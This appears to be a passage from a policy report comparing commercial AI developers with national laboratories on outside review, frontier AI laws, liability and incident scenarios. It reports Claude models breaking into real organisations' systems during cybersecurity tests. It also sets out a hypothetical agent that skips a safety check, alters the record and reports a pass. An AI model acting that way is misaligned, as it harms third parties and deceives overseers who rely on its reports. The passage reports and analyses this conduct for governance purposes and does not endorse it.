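METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers, has produced the most informative outside reviews of a commercial developer. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

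Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the earlier February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

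Greater access also meant that more information had to be kept secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they often do not when a government classifies something.

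Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. Amodei compares evaluators inside companies to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

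Even so, the review process has already helped uncover an incident that Anthropic had missed. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations after a partner's mistake left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents in July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

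Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better. A developer can therefore disclose the facts and still interpret them too favourably, so an outsider needs to see the records.

None of the laboratories appears to have published a comparable risk report on a model, or an outside review of one. They are subject to stronger inspection powers in law, since the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to information and METR has no such right at Anthropic. But the Department has refused some of the Board's requests, while Anthropic gave METR extensive data voluntarily. An inspector needs both a legal right to information and an organisation that respects it, and nobody inspecting AI models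 currently has both.

### Whether frontier AI laws bind a laboratory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does not currently bind any laboratory, because none has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act's text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Tuning a company's model would not normally bring a laboratory under the act, because tuning uses far less.

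If a laboratory exceeded the threshold, its contractor might well count as a person under the act. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The University of California, which runs Berkeley Lab, receives far more than that. Livermore's contractor earns far less in fees, but the Department also reimburses its much larger costs, and the act does not specify whether reimbursements count as revenue.

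Other parts of the act favour the laboratories. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer, which could include a management and operating contract. Under the US Constitution, states generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress agrees. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a California law on cleaning up a former nuclear research site near Los Angeles, partly because the law directly regulated work that Boeing was doing for the Department. A general AI law is more likely to survive in court than one that singles out a federal site, but California would probably still struggle to enforce the act against Livermore.

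The European Union's AI Act is also unlikely to apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory. The act can cover foreign developers, including public bodies, but its duties for general-purpose models begin when someone puts a model on the European market. It excludes AI for purely military, defence or national security purposes, and models made solely for scientific research.

Open weights are a harder case because people in Europe can download them. The act covers free models as well as paid ones, but only if the developer supplies them as part of a commercial activity. A laboratory that gave away a scientific model could argue that the model falls outside the act. Arcee AI would have a weaker argument for Genesis-Science-1. If that model is about as large as Arcee's last one, it will be well below the European threshold for systemic risk, so only the lighter duties would apply.

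Both laws still affect the laboratories indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI have to meet California's requirements for the frontier models they sell, so a laboratory that buys access gets a model with a published safety report.

### Who pays for the damage

A laboratory's contractor has unusual protection against nuclear claims. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy must pay its contractors' legal liabilities for any nuclear incident their work causes, even if they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The Department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) gives the limit as about $13.7 billion, adjusted for inflation every five years. The Department can commit the money before Congress appropriates it.

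The indemnity covers harm caused by AI only when nuclear material does the damage, though the accident can have almost any cause. When Congress passed the act, senators discussed a plane crashing into a reactor because the airline had maintained its engine badly, and they expected the act to cover the airline. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent overheated a furnace and released plutonium, the indemnity would probably cover the laboratory's contractor and even the company that supplied the agent. The act would provide no indemnity if the agent helped someone make a virus or damaged a hospital's computers, because neither would be a nuclear incident.

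Contractors have some protection in those cases too. The Department of Energy can use two other laws to indemnify a contractor, though it does not have to. Under the standard management contract, it also reimburses the contractor for many claims by outsiders, if money is available and the contractor's senior managers did not act in bad faith. Victims may find it harder to recover their losses, because the Department has sovereign immunity and people can sue it only where Congress has allowed them to.

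Indemnity weakens a contractor's financial reason to be careful. Congress recognised the problem in 1988, when it made indemnified contractors subject to fines for breaking nuclear safety rules. For a non-profit contractor, the fines cannot exceed a year's fees. No equivalent fines exist for unsafe AI.

A commercial developer has no general indemnity and could lose everything in a lawsuit, but its losses are limited to what it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least three quarters of the cost. California's AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size.

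Owners of commercial reactors share the cost of accidents in a way AI companies do not. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that after a serious accident at any plant, every owner may have to pay up to $165.9 million for each of its reactors. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar arrangement could give AI companies and the Department a stake in one another's precautions.

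### The two kinds of developer compared

| | Commercial developer | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run | Executives and the board; investors can withhold money | The laboratory's director and the Department; Congress can withhold money |
| Who may inspect | Evaluators the company admits; anyone with access can test a released model | The Department, its inspector general and GAO; only people with clearances if the model is secret |
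| What it must publish | Under California law, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No safety report on each model |
| Who pays for harm | The company, up to what it is worth | Usually the Department, by indemnity or by repaying the contractor |
| What staff risk by objecting | Their job and shares they have not yet received | Their job and, in secret work, their clearance |

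California's AI law protects only those company employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the largest developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. Other staff must rely on more general laws. Money can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI had agreements that could have cost departing employees their shares if they criticised the company.

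Laboratory staff have less money at stake, and the Department's rules forbid contractors from retaliating against them. But a weapons scientist who loses a clearance also loses the job, and courts will not usually reconsider whether the person deserved to keep the clearance. An AI engineer in open research can object more safely, because finding another employer is much easier.

### A model deceives its testers

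Suppose testers ask an agent to run a safety check. The agent reports a pass, but the logs show that it skipped the check and altered the record.

A commercial developer has specialists who can investigate, and it can retrain the model. It may not have to tell the state, because California counts deception as a reportable incident only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The company could describe this case in its next risk report, or decide that a patch has solved the problem and go ahead with the release.

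An open-science researcher at a laboratory might be eager to publish such a finding, since it would make a good paper and cost the laboratory no sales. But the laboratory may be unable to fix a model that it only hosts, and no rule clearly requires it to warn other laboratories using the same model. If the agent works on secret data, few people could check the explanation. Today the company would probably handle this case better, because it has more practice and can change the model, but it would also have more reason to conclude that the problem was small.

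### A dangerous ability before a political deadline

Suppose the Department plans to release the weights of a new protein model at a White House event. Two weeks before the event, scientists find that the model can design toxins that DNA-screening software misses.

A company in this position might lose sales by waiting. If it expected the model to bring in $50 million a week, a month's delay would cost it roughly $200 million, less whatever customers spent on its older models in the meantime. Companies sometimes accept such costs, as Anthropic did when it delayed Mythos.

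A laboratory would lose no revenue by delaying a model, and the executive order sets no penalty for lateness. The laboratory could also demonstrate the model at the event without releasing the weights. But its scientists would have to persuade officials who had promised a release and who might give a fixed deadline more weight than an uncertain risk.

The first nuclear test had a deadline of this kind. General Leslie Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began on 17 July 1945. Thunderstorms on the morning of 16 July delayed the test by only about an hour and a half. The fallout drifted over ranches and towns whose residents had received no warning. The scientists had considered the danger and prepared for an evacuation, but they did not wait for a day with better weather.

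A laboratory could therefore delay a release while losing less revenue than a company would, but its scientists would have less control over the decision. Requiring someone outside the Genesis Mission to approve each release of weights would help, because that person would not have made any promises to the White House.

### The money stops

Suppose a project has a budget of $10 million and plans to spend $8 million on data and training, then $2 million on safety tests. After training is complete, the project loses the remaining $2 million.

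If Congress cut the programme or the Department moved the money elsewhere, a laboratory could lose only 20% of a model's budget but all of the funding for testing it. Its scientists would then have a finished but untested model, which they might share with colleagues so as not to waste the work.

A company can lose its investors just as suddenly, and its creditors may then want to sell its model weights. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. A laboratory's weights would normally stay with the government, which is safer if someone remains responsible for them.

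Both kinds of developer could prevent much of this by testing during training and setting aside money to shut projects down properly. Owners of American nuclear power plants already have to save for dismantling them. An AI project would need much less, since storing or deleting model weights costs almost nothing, but its budget has to cover someone to do it.
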